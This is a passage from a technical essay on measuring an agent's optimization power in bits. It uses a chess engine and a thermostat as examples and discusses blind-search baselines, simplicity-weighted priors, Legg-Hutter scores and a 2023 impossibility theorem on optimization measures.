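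Yudkowsky counts Deep Blue's games either as one effort or as many, which does not settle what counts as one task. A sensible convention is to end a task when success or failure becomes clear, which is after each game of chess or each heater decision. That convention gives the ranking most people would want, though this may be because they already know which ranking they want.

Every system must also be tested on the same tasks. Otherwise, an engine that only plays chess averages 173, while a system that plays equally well and also controls a heater averages 87. When all systems are scored on both tasks, with a blind guess counted as 0, the more versatile system averages 87.1, slightly more than the engine's 86.6, and the thermostat averages 0.5.

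### A natural unit

The difference score is less sensitive to units than a ratio with a logarithm in the denominator, because switching from one unit to another adds the same amount to every system's score and leaves the ranking alone. But the zero point moves, so a tester can no longer tell whether a system beats blind search. The natural unit is the amount of the resource that one blind try uses on the task in question. The score is then

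log₂(resource that blind search would need / resource used),

and it works for energy or time as well as evaluations. Suppose that trying out one random chess game takes a microjoule, and that the engine draws 100 watts for 40 seconds, or 4,000 joules. It has used as much energy as 4 billion blind tries and scores 173 again.

Counting every system as using at least the resources of one try stops a system from earning points by doing almost nothing. But someone has to build or imagine a blind searcher for every task and decide how efficient it is. If engineers halved the energy of a blind try, every other system's score on that task would fall by a point, even though those systems had not changed.

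### A simplicity-weighted baseline

The program that prints ten million zeros completes a single task with a single output, so averaging doesn't lower its difference score, which is nearly ten million. A baseline that makes simple outcomes more probable cuts the score to about the length of the program, or 100 bits.

The same baseline limits the busy thermostat's score without averaging. With the 50-bit rule assumed earlier, the thermostat's difference score is at most 37. A program that listed the engine's 40 moves would need about 205 bits plus a little overhead, which is probably shorter than any program that could work them out. The engine therefore keeps most of its 205 bits and could score close to 173. Over thousands of games, however, its bits can't exceed the length of the shortest program that plays as well, so further games eventually add no bits.

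*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) offers a related reference point that counts running time. It measures a task's difficulty by the computation needed to search for an acceptable solution, trying short, fast programs first. The logarithm of that computation is roughly the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. For a 100-bit program that runs for ten million steps, this is about 123 bits. Subtracting the logarithm of the running time, about 23 bits, leaves 100, so a short program's score again can't exceed its length. The measure also has to include the work of checking, because many tasks involve chance and a search can't stop until it has established that a solution is good enough.

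These baselines need a reference computer and a shortest program that no general method can find. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the standard theorem that switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. The constant matters little when scores run to millions of bits, but here a constant of a few hundred bits would be larger than the gap between the engine and the thermostat.

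Simplicity weighting distorts scores much more when a tester applies it to the tasks instead of the outcomes. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights environments by simplicity, depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Suppose describing the heater takes 50 bits and describing chess takes 300 (both figures are invented). The heater's weight is then 2²⁵⁰ times that of chess, so the thermostat's 1 point outweighs the engine's 173.

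The effect of choosing a different computer is also no longer limited to a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice can push any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg-Hutter score and AIXI, the ideal agent, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their construction gives great weight to an environment that gives no further reward once the agent first departs from a chosen policy. A thermostat's rule is a computable policy, so it could also score near the maximum. This would require a contrived computer, but nobody has found a principled way to say which computers are natural.

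### The 2023 impossibility result

The closest published result is *Optimisation Measures*, in which mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure of optimization based on a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They compare two probability distributions over outcomes: the default, without optimization, and the one that an action produces. They list seven requirements for the measure.

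1. It changes smoothly, without jumps.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
4. It is zero when expected utility stays at its default level.
5. A higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. The score for a gamble is the average of the scores for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
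7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

Their theorem states that a measure meets the first six requirements exactly when it is expected utility on some scale, with zero at the default level. One example divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. So the six requirements don't contradict each other. The impossibility comes from the seventh, which requires the measure to be interesting, because one that just repeats expected utility isn't. That requirement is informal, so the authors describe the theorem as moderately strong evidence and allow that a cleverly chosen scale might still produce something new.

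The theorem doesn't involve resources, which don't appear in *Optimisation Measures*, so it neither supports dividing by them nor rules it out. It also covers only one act of optimization at a time. *Optimisation Measures* presents sequences of acts as the most interesting direction for future work, and suggests that scores for independent events should add up, as Shannon's measure of information does. Optimization power in bits already adds up this way, which is why two copies have 2O bits in the proof about copying. Anyone who extended the post's approach to sequences and then penalized resource use would have to choose between search neutrality and copy neutrality.

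The post does reveal a weakness in the numerator that all the formulas in the score table share. Yudkowsky's bits meet requirements 2, 3 and 6 but fail 1, 4 and 5. In the post's example, three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another is a gamble that produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The reliable action has an expected utility of 3, compared with 2 for the gamble, but it scores only log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79. With equal numbers of evaluations, the difference score would rank the gamble higher.

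Whether that is a fault depends on what the number is for. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked why robbing someone and getting away with it should require less optimization than taking a menial job that pays more. One reply conceded that a measure could reasonably track how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is. The difference score measures difficulty in that sense, since it depends on how long blind search would take.

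Any such measure depends heavily on the default distribution, which the theorem takes as given. Another comment on the post quotes an essay about a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The baseline has to be random turns at every intersection, so whoever constructs it must ignore the driver's competence but use everything else they know about the city. In a discussion of mattmacdermott's earlier review, a reader made a similar point about getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The reader argued that working out the right default is nearly the whole problem.

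In chess, the difference score depends heavily on the baseline. It is 173 when the baseline player moves at random. If that player instead finds the best move half the time, each of the engine's moves is worth 1 bit, the game is worth 40 bits, and the score drops to 8. If the player finds it 60% of the time, the score is −2.

The paper's preferred way out of the theorem, an idea from Scott Garrabrant, drops requirement 6. It measures optimization by the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce a result at least as good. The size of the disturbance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. This meets the other five requirements, but it would make the trouble with thermostats worse. A thermostat that picks the right heater setting 99% of the time, where a coin flip would be right 50% of the time, gets 2.3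 bits. At 99.9% it gets 4.0 bits, and a thermostat that is never wrong gets an infinite score even before dividing by resources.
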